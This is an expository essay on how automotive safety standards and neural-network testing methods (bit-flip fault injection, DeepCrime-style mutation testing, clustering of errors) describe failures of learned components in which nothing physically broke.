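Carmakers have two main safety standards for electronic systems. The older, ISO 26262, covers systems that malfunction. The newer, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as built. A third document, published in 2024, adapts both to AI. Together, they give engineers a way to describe a failure in which nothing broke, which could be the beginning of a fault model.

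### Malfunctioning behaviour

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that an electronic system causes by malfunctioning. Engineers list these hazards and add safeguards against the random hardware failures and systematic failures that could lead to them. They give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. The level depends on how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, how well people could still control the car, and how badly someone could be hurt.

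Under ISO 26262, a system malfunctions when it departs from its intended function, so the standard assumes that the intended function is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses potholes to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If nobody has written a requirement for the car to slow down on bad roads, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the standard gives engineers no reason to add a safeguard.

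Werling and colleagues see a bigger problem in ISO 26262's principle that developers should fix every error they find. Suppose a car has to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and judge the distance to within 1 metre. No current system can do this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations. The standard lets engineers accept a small failure rate for hardware that wears out, but it makes no such allowance for a detector that occasionally misses someone. Engineers can analyse a learned component's failures, as Salay and colleagues argued, but under the standard they would never finish correcting them.

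### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers what BSI's *Driving safety forward* calls "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". The standard attributes this behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which can be gaps in the specification or limits on performance. For example, a specification might omit potholes, or a camera might perform poorly in glare.

An insufficiency causes no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the hazard. Foreseeable misuse can count as one, as when a driver stops paying attention while using a system that needs supervision. In the invented braking detector, poor recognition of people behind bicycles is a performance insufficiency, and a person pushing a bicycle is the triggering condition.

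ISO considers functional insufficiencies particularly relevant to machine learning, but concedes that they could count as systematic faults. It treats them separately because they need different countermeasures. The boundary between the two is therefore partly a convention about which methods engineers should use.

### One collision with two explanations

An example from Werling and colleagues shows how similar the two descriptions are. A self-driving car is following another car in a motorway traffic jam. The car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The self-driving car does not react in time, stays in the middle of its lane and hits the stopped vehicle.

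A broken memory cell could have caused the collision. The collision could also have happened with the radar in perfect condition, because the software that interprets radar signals sometimes has difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. The table shows both explanations from cause to consequence.

| Step | Something broke | Nothing broke |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying cause | Fault: a bit in the radar's memory is stuck at 1 | Functional insufficiency: the software is poor at recognising stationary vehicles |
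| What sets it off | Activation: the radar stores a distance that needs a 0 in that position | Triggering condition: a vehicle has stopped between the lanes |
| Wrong result inside the car | Error: the stored distance is too large | Output insufficiency: the software reports the vehicle too late |
| Result on the road | Failure: the car does not brake in time | Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake in time |

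The terms in the third row match only loosely. Avižienis and colleagues would call the late report a failure of the radar software and a fault in the car as a whole, so the right word depends on which system an engineer is discussing.

Since both explanations end in the same hazard, engineers can set one target for both. Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

rate of deaths = rate of the scenario × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(death).

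In their example, the car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours, always crashes if it doesn't react, and kills someone in one crash out of ten. A car that never reacted would cause 1/50 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. If the developers allow one death per billion hours, the probability of not reacting can be at most 10⁻⁹ / 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe BMW's car.

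Under the tables in ISO 26262, the same hazard gets ASIL B. This level determines which development and testing practices the engineers must follow, but it does not correspond directly to a probability like one in two million.

### Fault models in the AI standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses fault models for machine learning and defines a fault model as "a simplifying abstraction of real effects likely to cause errors" (ISO/IEC, 2024). To build one, engineers first describe the system and its elements. They then identify how each element could fail, for example by applying guide words such as "more", "less" or "late". Finally, they simulate or work out the consequences. If they do this for every element, the analysis is complete at the level of abstraction they chose.

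The stuck-at model follows the same procedure, with lines in a circuit as the elements. For machine learning, however, the report lists only areas to examine: the datasets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between developing the model and managing its safety. It also suggests applying FMEA to the training process to look for sources of bias and other limitations. FMEA suits training better than the finished network because training has recognisable steps.

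Elsewhere, the ISO/IEC report interprets a requirement for fault detection from IEC 61508. For AI, it can mean checking whether conditions have shifted, new kinds of object have appeared or the rules have changed. "Fault" here means a change in the world, which could happen while the system is in perfect condition. The report also describes simulating hardware errors during training to make a network more tolerant of them, which works because developers can predict what those errors will look like.

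*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) brings the two vocabularies closer together. According to BSI, it addresses risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI. Its clause "Error concepts, fault models and causal models" covers the chain from cause to effect, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. The causal model is meant to explain where functional insufficiencies come from, so that developers can derive safety requirements and countermeasures.

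*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) relates the root causes of AI errors to safety requirements, datasets and model design. For the blocked lane, the developers might have forgotten to require a response to vehicles stopped between lanes, collected too few examples of them, or chosen a network that discards useful radar signals. Each cause needs a different repair, but the developers can't tell from the late report alone which one is responsible.

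Skoglund and colleagues also ran a fault injection experiment on a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. The network receives measurements of voltage, current and temperature. ISO 26262 already lists typical ways sensors fail. A signal can go out of range, have a constant offset, get stuck at a plausible value or oscillate. The team imitated stuck signals by forcing individual bits of the measurements to 0 or 1. Each of the three inputs had 62 bits, and each bit could be stuck at either value, so there were 372 possible single faults.

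Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimated charge. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but temperature faults affected the estimate least. Skoglund and colleagues suggest this is because the network weights the inputs differently. The experiment had a clear fault model because it injected ordinary sensor faults. They had no comparable list of faults for poor training data or for data that no longer represents the conditions of use, and they recommend assessing the data and monitoring the system in service.

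*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how nine standards and regulations treat five limitations of neural networks. Networks may generalise badly to new situations, need too much computing power, be hard to explain, produce implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in the air, or react badly to small changes in the input. The paper finds that ISO 26262 addresses none of these, and that only UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, addresses all five. UL 4600 mentions adversarial inputs and unpredictable behaviour, and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

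Pavlitska and colleagues still conclude that the standards do not fully cover these limitations. Their five categories are also too general to serve as a fault model, because a tester can't inject "bad generalisation" without first deciding which unfamiliar object the network should fail to recognise.

### Can engineers list the triggering conditions?

With the new terms, engineers can still analyse a failure as a chain of causes. A hardware fault model usually also gives them a finite list of faults, failure rates from experience, and grounds for treating some faults as independent. Functional insufficiencies are harder to list, harder to assign rates to, and harder to justify treating as independent.

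ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, which acknowledges that the list will be incomplete. It also mentions "injection of potential triggering conditions" as a way to test a system. For the blocked lane, this would mean parking a vehicle between two lanes and sending an intact car towards it, so it differs from fault injection despite the similar name. Like the test with pictures of bicycles, it measures the car's accuracy in situations that somebody thought to include.

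Werling and colleagues recommend designed experiments to find out which conditions matter. In one example, a team investigates four factors that might affect the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped vehicle: how far the vehicle sticks out, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and the amount of rain. The team first sets all four factors low, then raises one at a time. It runs each of these five combinations 20 times and finds that speed and how far the vehicle sticks out both matter. The team then runs all 16 combinations of low and high settings six times each. In these 96 runs, four fewer than before, it finds that the angle matters too.

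The data are simulated, so the reason is easy to check. Apart from random noise, the detection distance follows

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃,

where x₁ is the position, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, each set to −1 (low) or +1 (high). When the speed is low, the two terms containing the angle become −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0, so the angle has no effect. When the speed is high, they become −4x₂. The first experiment changed the angle only at low speed and therefore could not reveal its effect.

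A triggering condition can thus be a combination of circumstances that are each harmless alone. Each additional factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so 20 such factors have more than a million combinations. Werling and colleagues keep the work manageable by assuming that a few factors and simple interactions usually dominate. The stuck-at model also relies on a simplifying assumption, but an engineer knows how many lines the circuit has. No one has a complete list of the factors on a road, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to find every hazardous scenario.

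### Failure rates and independence

Engineers can estimate how often a component fails because of an insufficiency, but the estimate depends on the data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, warn that an error rate measured on a dataset is not directly usable as a safety indicator. They discuss a theorem that limits how much worse a model can perform in use than it did in training. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, the limit is

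√(VC / N),

where N is the number of training examples and VC measures how flexible the model is. For a model with a VC of 100,000, limiting the difference to 10⁻⁵ takes about 10¹⁵ examples, because √(10⁵ / 10¹⁵) = 10⁻⁵. This is far too many to collect.

The number is so large partly because the theorem relies on the examples used for training. With new, independent test examples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on the error rate after about 300,000 examples without a mistake. But both calculations depend on the operational profile, and Delseny and colleagues say nobody has solved the problem of relating error rates on a dataset to those in the real world.

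Rare situations make direct testing impractical even with perfect data. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to react to a blocked lane less than once in two million encounters, testers would need about six million encounters in a row without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that would take 300 million hours of driving.

Werling and colleagues reduce the amount of testing needed by using three sensors to detect obstacles: a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. In one example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Their estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so the first sensor is not assumed to be perfect. If misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. Supporting this figure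 by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters with pedestrians without a failure.

The advantage largely disappears if the sensors tend to fail together. Suppose each of the three sensors misses 2 obstacles in 1,000. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same obstacle about 12 times in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses involve the same difficult obstacles, all three miss an obstacle 1,000 times in a million. The car then fails more than 80 times as often, although each sensor is as accurate as before.

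Radar and lidar can share such a weakness, since both can have trouble with stationary objects. According to Werling and colleagues, technical measures can often stop a hardware or software fault in one component from affecting another, but using different types of sensor reduces their shared performance problems and often cannot eliminate them. Delseny and colleagues suggest using different training data, models or sensors in each backup, but consider it an open problem to estimate how well this prevents shared failures.

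Engineers can still include the dependence in a calculation if they know its causes. Werling and colleagues simulated the blocked lane with factors that affect several sensors at once. In this illustrative model, the car caused 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours in that scenario alone, mainly because of its high speed, compared with 0.15 for human drivers across all scenarios. The developers in the example limited how much faster the car could travel than traffic in the next lane, instead of retraining the sensors' software. They could do this without a list of defects in the networks, but only because they had already identified the scenario.

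### When the input counts as the fault

Delseny and colleagues use the word "fault" differently from ISO 21448. They consider two categories of faults during operation: conditions unlike those in training, and adversarial inputs. In their terms, the person pushing the bicycle would be the fault. Under ISO 21448, that person would be a triggering condition, and analysts would look for an insufficiency inside the car.

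Both descriptions fit the view of a fault as the judged cause of an error, but they suggest different remedies. If the fault is an unfamiliar input, engineers can add a monitor that recognises such inputs and switches to a simpler backup system. If the fault is an insufficiency in the detector, they will try to improve its requirements, training data or design. Delseny and colleagues are discussing inputs beyond what the network can handle, so they focus on monitors, but they warn that these are not guaranteed to be reliable.

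Treating inputs as faults is convenient for a tester, who can supply an unfamiliar object and see whether the monitor responds. But it makes the fault model open-ended, because nobody can list everything a car might encounter. It also misses the familiar-looking inputs that Dario and colleagues discussed.

The standards also divide harmful inputs by whether someone intended the harm. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO assigns attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers would look to ISO 21448 if mud on a stop sign caused a car to miss it, and to ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker's sticker did, although the weakness in the network may be identical. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore propose analysing safety and security together. In their demonstration, they assigned risk levels by judgement, without incident data.

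### From a target for the car to a target for its AI

Even engineers who accept the new vocabulary may struggle to connect an acceptable risk for the whole car with an acceptable error rate for a network inside it. Werling and colleagues criticise all three car standards on this point. ISO 26262 starts by assuming that the function is safe. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the target for the whole vehicle among its components, but is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already divided it. ISO confirms that hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle is outside that standard's scope.

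An engineer might therefore know that a car is allowed to ignore at most one blocked lane in two million, and that its radar software misses one stationary vehicle in 1,000, but still have no standard method for deciding whether the software is good enough. That depends on the other sensors, how often the sensors fail together, and whether a late reaction still reduces the force of the crash.

The problem is less serious when a driver has to supervise the car. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system drifts out of its lane once every 1,000 hours. The driver can usually correct this, and a simple limit on steering force prevents sudden swerves. Testers can measure such a rate on the road, but when the driver is allowed to look away, the permitted failure rate is too low to measure in road tests.

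Under ISO 26262, combining several imperfect sensors also does little to help developers meet a strict requirement. The standard allows them to meet it with two components developed to a lower integrity level, but each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Radar software that sometimes misses a stationary vehicle can't, even if the camera and lidar would almost always detect it.

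Werling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting with the car's dangerous behaviour, much as STPA does. At that stage, they don't distinguish between a flipped bit, a programming mistake and a wrong classification, since any of these could make the car brake unnecessarily. Later in development, they still use ISO 26262 to control hardware and software faults, and they use statistical models for insufficiencies. They recommend that a new or revised standard link integrity levels to failure probabilities, so engineers can use both kinds of analysis to meet the same target.

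## What can be broken inside a neural network or its training, and what does that reveal?

The standards include terms for a failure in which nothing broke, but injecting a fault means changing something. In a neural network, a tester can corrupt the numbers in its calculation or deliberately make a mistake while training it. Some researchers instead start with a group of similar errors and infer a fault from them. Each approach gives testers something to count, but it is less clear whether any of them covers failures like the braking detector's, where the network is intact and its developers trained it as they intended.

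### Flipped bits and stuck neurons

Computers often store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E, and 23 bits give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is normally

±(1 + f) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷.

The braking detector's weight for shape is 2, so f is 0 and E is 128, or 10000000 in binary. The table shows the effect of flipping a single bit of this weight.

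| Flipped bit | New weight | Pedestrian | Person pushing a bicycle | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Brakes | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Last bit of the fraction | 2.0000002 | Brakes | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Last bit of the exponent | 4 | Brakes | Brakes | Does not brake |
| Second bit of the exponent | About 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| First bit of the exponent | 0 | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake |

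Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about one part in eight million. Flipping a bit of the exponent usually multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two, and the first exponent bit has the largest effect. Flipping that bit would change a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would dominate the calculation.

With the weight doubled to 4, the system detects the person with the bicycle, whom it had missed, but the car also brakes for the bus-shelter poster. The correction is a coincidence, so a tester who found it would not learn why the healthy detector misses people.

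Physical faults have a proper fault model. The detector's three parameters have 3 × 32 = 96 bits, so a tester could try all 96 possible single-bit flips. Larger networks have too many bits to test each one, but a tester can still count them and test a random sample. A tester can also list possible faults by neuron, a small unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple formula to the total. If a broken circuit holds a neuron's output at 0, the stuck-at model describes the fault.

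*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early tool for injecting such faults in TensorFlow. This Google software represents a network as a graph of operations such as additions and multiplications. The tool copies the graph and replaces each operation with a version that can corrupt its own output. The tester can flip a bit in one or all of the output's numbers, substitute random values, or set every number to 0. The tool then compares the network's result with the result of a fault-free run on the same input. Engineers call a wrong result that comes without a crash or a warning silent data corruption.

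The team tested 11 models, including some that classify digits and traffic signs and one that steers a car. In each type of test, they injected 1,000 faults for each of 10 inputs. When they flipped a single bit per run, fewer than 1% of the faults corrupted the output of a recurrent network, which reuses earlier results as it works through an input. When the tool injected a fault into every type of operation, the rate rose to about 38%.

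The location of the fault also mattered. In one network, nearly every fault in the step that picks the highest-scoring label produced a wrong answer, while faults in subtractions seldom did. The steering model was more sensitive to faults than the classifiers, because any large change in its output turns the wheel, whereas a classifier's answer stays the same as long as the right label still has the highest score.

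These figures don't measure ordinary accuracy, because they compare each run that has an injected fault with a fault-free run. ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers, chose the right label only 63% of the time without any injected faults. If a fault-free network labels a cyclist as a road sign and gives the same answer after a bit flips, the fault counts as having no effect.

Engineers can also use the figures to estimate risk. Suppose 100 physical faults occur in a network's calculations every billion hours, and 5% of those faults corrupt the output. The expected rate is then 5 corrupted outputs per billion hours, which is within the limit of 10 failures per billion hours that Chen and colleagues give for the strictest level of ISO 26262.

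TensorFI can also represent some software bugs, because it corrupts the output of an operation without specifying the cause. The compiler bug that sometimes made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token is one example. But Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs are correct and that the learning algorithm and stored parameters are free of faults. They also assume that the fault disappears if the computer repeats the operation, whereas a flipped bit in a stored parameter would affect every later input until someone reloaded the network.

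Injecting physical faults therefore measures how reliably a computer runs what the network learned. A braking detector could pass every such test and still miss the person with the bicycle, because that error is part of what it learned.

### Silent corruption during training

Chen and colleagues inject faults only while a finished network is in use, reasoning that training usually happens once and that developers can check the result. That reasoning is less reassuring for large language models, whose training can use thousands of chips for months. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* cites Meta's report of more than 100 failures during the training of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Engineers soon notice a failure that stops training, but they may not detect a chip that occasionally returns a wrong number.

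The danger is that training builds on its own results. In the simplest method, each step changes a parameter by

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the network's error, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.5, the parameter should fall by 0.0005.

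If the last bit of the gradient's exponent flips, the computer reads 0.5 as 1, so the parameter falls by 0.001. Later steps will probably correct this. If the first bit of the exponent flips, the parameter falls by about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and the developers will soon see that something is wrong. The hardest case is a faulty chip that makes the same modest mistake at every step, because training might then settle on different parameters without ever failing visibly.

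Checking the finished network may not reveal that its training was corrupted. An accuracy test detects the corruption only if it lowers accuracy on the test examples. Developers also have no fault-free run to compare with unless they repeat the whole training, and even then the two networks would probably differ without any corruption, because training normally involves some randomness. Anyone who deliberately injects mistakes into training has the same problem.

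### Making a mistake on purpose

Mutation testing, which programmers use to check their tests, has an equivalent for neural networks. Testers alter the training data or the training program, retrain the network to produce a "mutant", and see whether the tests detect a difference.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, built a tool that makes 24 kinds of change, which they call mutation operators.

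| What the tool changes | Number of operators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give some of the examples wrong labels |
| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions, the formulas that neurons apply to their totals | 3 | Remove one |
| Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples | 5 | Add a penalty for large weights |
| Weights | 3 | Choose their starting values differently |
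| Loss function, the formula for the network's error | 1 | Use a different formula |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | 2 | Use a different rule |
| Validation data, which developers use to monitor training | 1 | Remove the data |

The operators imitate mistakes that developers have made. The team began with three catalogues of faults, including the taxonomy that Humbatova and other colleagues had based partly on interviews. Two of the researchers read the original reports and discarded any fault that always crashes the program, since every test would detect it. They turned the rest into 35 operators and implemented 24. Ten of the 11 they left out alter the network's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Changing one layer often requires changing others and can crash the program.

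A tester can't just train one mutant and compare its answers with the original's. Training usually starts from random parameters, so two networks trained in the same way will disagree about some inputs. DeepCrime therefore trains 20 networks normally and 20 with the mistake, then compares their accuracies on the test set. It counts the mistake as detected if the difference is statistically significant, with p below 0.05, and large enough by a measure called Cohen's d, which must be at least 0.5:

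d = (average accuracy without the mistake − average accuracy with it) / standard deviation.

Suppose the normal networks average 95% accuracy and the mutants 94%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in each group. Then d is 1 and p is about 0.003, so the test set detects the mistake. If the mutants averaged 94.7%, d would be 0.3 and p about 0.35, and DeepCrime would count the mistake as undetected even if it slightly reduced accuracy.

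A good test set should detect small mistakes as well as large ones. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the mistake is deleting up to 99% of the training data. Measuring accuracy on the training examples reveals any deletion above 5%, but the test set reveals only deletions of 25% or more. The test set's mutation score is the share of the detectable range it covers, (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79.

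The mutation score resembles a coverage figure, with the test set as the safeguard being evaluated. In one experiment with a network that read handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 images had a score of 1. When the team kept only the 4,813 images that the network classified with complete confidence, the score fell to 0.12. Across five learning systems, the experiments took 13,400 rounds of training.

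The score also doesn't measure the network's accuracy, although it depends on differences in accuracy between the network and its mutants. A mediocre network can therefore have an excellent test set. An image helps detect an injected mistake only if the original network gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong, so the score gives little information about the original network's own failures.

The braking detector's developers left bicycles out of the training scenes from the start. The normal network already contains the mistake, so a tester has no bicycle scenes to delete and no better network to compare it with. If the developers had included bicycles, a tester could have deleted those scenes to make a mutant. If the test scenes had no bicycles either, the mutant's accuracy would hardly have changed, and the tester would have learned that the tests had a gap.

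### Do injected mistakes resemble real ones?

DeepCrime's operators come from reports of real faults, but the networks they produce may not fail in the same way as networks with real faults. The same problem arises when testing ordinary software with artificial faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. They trained each faulty network, its repaired version and the mutants of the repaired version five times each. For every test input, they recorded how often the repaired network was right while the faulty network or mutant was wrong.

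The following invented figures for three inputs show how they compared a mutant with a real fault.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the input exposes the mutant | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| How often it exposes the real fault | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The smaller numbers for each image add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8. Coupling is this sum divided by the mutant's total, 1.2, which gives 0.67. It measures how far the images that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the same 0.8 divided by the sum of the larger numbers, 2.2, which gives 0.36. Overlap is lower because it also counts the third image, which exposes only the real fault.

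For most of DeepCrime's operators, the median coupling was above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6, so an input that exposes an injected mistake is fairly likely to expose the real one. The median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so networks with injected mistakes and networks with real ones fail on largely different inputs. Mutants resembled faults in training data less closely than faults in training programs.

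Some of the coupling may also come from chance. Even two normally trained networks disagree about difficult inputs, and a faulty network will probably get many of those wrong. A mutation that did almost nothing could therefore appear coupled to a real fault. Ahmed and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding DeepCrime mutants that fail the tool's detection test.

They also tested a method that needs less computation because it edits a network after training. Its operators include adding noise to weights, swapping neurons and setting a neuron's output to 0, so they closely resemble physical faults. The mutants it produced had a median overlap with the real faults of below 0.2, and retrained mutants had the higher median overlap for 64 of the 86 faults. Damaging a trained network is therefore a poor way to imitate a mistake in its training, much as flipping bits in a program is a poor substitute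 for a programmer's mistake.

Editing a trained network remains attractive because retraining takes so long. In *TEASMA* (2023), Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues timed both methods on one small network that reads digits. Mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with edits to the trained network and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. *MuFF* (2025) applies DeepCrime's statistical definition of detection to a newer tool that edits trained networks, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it produces mutants about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime. For a large language model, even one extra round of training may cost too much, let alone 20 for each mistake.

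Real faults are also hard to collect. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that only about 3% of the deep-learning faults people report on GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers, are reproducible. They also report that even in published collections, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues could reproduce only 52% of the faults (*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, 2024). The faults available for comparison may therefore not be typical.

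Many faults are too complicated for a single operator to reproduce. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that judges from a photograph whether a car crash was minor, moderate or severe. It was right about 32% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. Its developer had chosen the wrong number of output neurons, an unsuitable activation function and an unsuitable loss function. Jahan and colleagues link 21.67% of faults to layers, which DeepCrime can't alter, so they added ten operators for layers. They also injected more than one type of mistake into some networks, with an average of three types in each.

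A catalogue based on requests for help on a programmers' website will include mainly the mistakes that people noticed. A network that does no better than guessing obviously needs repair. But the braking detector might have excellent accuracy on scenes without bicycles, so its developers would have no reason to ask for help.

It can also be unclear which mistake a faulty network has, because more than one change may repair it. A network that has learned too little, for instance, might need a higher learning rate or simply more training. Similarly, changing any one of the braking detector's three parameters would have corrected the miss. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested tools that try to identify the mistake. Judged by the known repairs, the best of the existing specialised tools found an average of 31% of the faults. When the team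 also accepted other repairs that worked at least as well, the best result rose to 61%. GPT-4, a general language model now several years old, reached 91%.

### Inferring faults from similar errors

Researchers can begin with the errors of a normally trained network instead of choosing a mistake and looking for its effects. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, wanted to compare test sets by the number of distinct problems they reveal. Because a hundred errors may have the same cause, they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault.

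The researchers first run the network on its training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong. A separate image network, VGG-16, converts each of these images into 512 numbers that represent features such as shapes and colours. The researchers add two more numbers, one for the correct label and one for the network's wrong label. One algorithm compresses the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, and another finds clusters, regions where many images lie close together. The researchers discard images that belong to no cluster.

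Both algorithms have adjustable settings, such as the smallest number of images that can form a cluster. The researchers tried several combinations and chose the one that separated the clusters best, according to two standard scores and their own inspection of the features. The table gives some of the results.

| Images | Network | Errors collected | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 |
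| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 |
| Small colour photographs | 12-layer network | 2,880 | 187 |
| Small colour photographs | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 |

To check whether the errors in a cluster share a cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of one cluster, with the correct labels. They then tested each retrained network on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters, all images that the original networks had got wrong. They did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters.

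| Network | Average accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Average accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The difference is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary and that developers could use them to decide which training images to collect. It is weaker evidence that each cluster has its own cause, because the images in a cluster look alike and tend to share both the correct label and the network's wrong one. Training a network on more photographs of cats that it used to label as dogs will probably improve its results on similar cats, whatever caused the original errors.

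The improvement on other clusters is also hard to interpret. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones, but retraining on the original data alone would probably also correct some of the errors, because each round of training produces a slightly different network. The check covered only the ten largest of each network's more than 170 clusters.

Suppose the braking detector misses people pushing bicycles, people under umbrellas and people in wheelchairs. It may have received a low score for shape in all three cases, and a larger weight for shape could correct them together. Grouping the images by appearance would still probably produce three clusters and therefore three faults. A single cluster can also contain misses with different causes. In a cluster of people with bicycles at night, the detector might have missed some because of the bicycle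 and others because of the dark.

The method therefore groups similar errors and defines each group as a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters are an approximation and that the notion of a fault is "elusive" in neural networks. They nevertheless assume that every misprediction implies a fault, which *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* denies. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) considers a similar argument, that machine learning is software and so its unwanted behaviour signals a bug. The number of clusters depends on the algorithms' settings, whereas the number of lines that could be stuck in a circuit doesn't depend on how the tester groups the wrong outputs.

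The approach can still improve testing. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that test sets with more varied images tended to cover more clusters. For LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.37, depending on the size of the test set. Researchers had also proposed measuring how many of a network's neurons a test set activates, as an equivalent of code coverage, but these measures showed no consistent relationship with the number of clusters it covered.

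In *TopoMap*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) separate the fault from its symptoms. They first group all the test inputs by their features, without looking at the network's answers. They then inject known mistakes with DeepCrime and check whether the inputs that expose a mistake lie close together.

They report that groups containing 9% of the inputs detected the injected mistakes every time, while a random selection of the same size detected them 65% of the time. The comparison favours the groups because the researchers start with the group that has the highest proportion of inputs exposing the mistake and add groups until they detect it, which guarantees detection. The small number of inputs needed is more informative, since it suggests that the effects of a training mistake are often concentrated in certain kinds of input.

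Clusters are therefore plausible symptoms, but a cluster doesn't identify its cause. De Vita and colleagues point out that a change to the whole training process, such as different starting weights, may hurt performance most on inputs that were already hard to learn. Two unrelated mistakes could therefore cause errors in the same cluster.

Of the methods discussed here, clustering most directly examines the failures of an intact, normally trained network, because it starts with them. It is also the least independent of accuracy testing, because it groups the errors found by an accuracy test. If the test images don't include a person pushing a bicycle, clustering can't reveal that the network fails on such people.

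### Injected faults and failures in use

Testers also inject faults into parts of an AI system other than the network. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* reviews 160 papers and code repositories published between 2001 and 2024. It divides AI systems into six layers, from the user-facing service down to the hardware, and compares the failures researchers have recorded with the faults that tools can simulate. It finds discrepancies between the two and argues that tool developers take too little account of the failures others have analysed.

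In the service layer, for example, the survey traces failures to bad data, programming mistakes, faulty deployment, network problems and attacks. The injection tools for this layer simulate bad data, faults in the connections between programs, network problems and attacks. They can delay messages or corrupt a file. Deployment faults, such as running an outdated model or allocating too little computing power, have no category of their own among these tools.

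The tools can also imitate drift, the gradual change in data after a model has been trained. They do this by altering the stream of inputs and leaving the model unchanged, so the test measures how well an intact model handles unfamiliar data. The survey also counts hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, among the failures of AI services. None of the four categories of injected fault at this layer reproduces a hallucination by an intact model on an ordinary question.

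## Can a learned component's wrong outputs be injected without knowing their cause?

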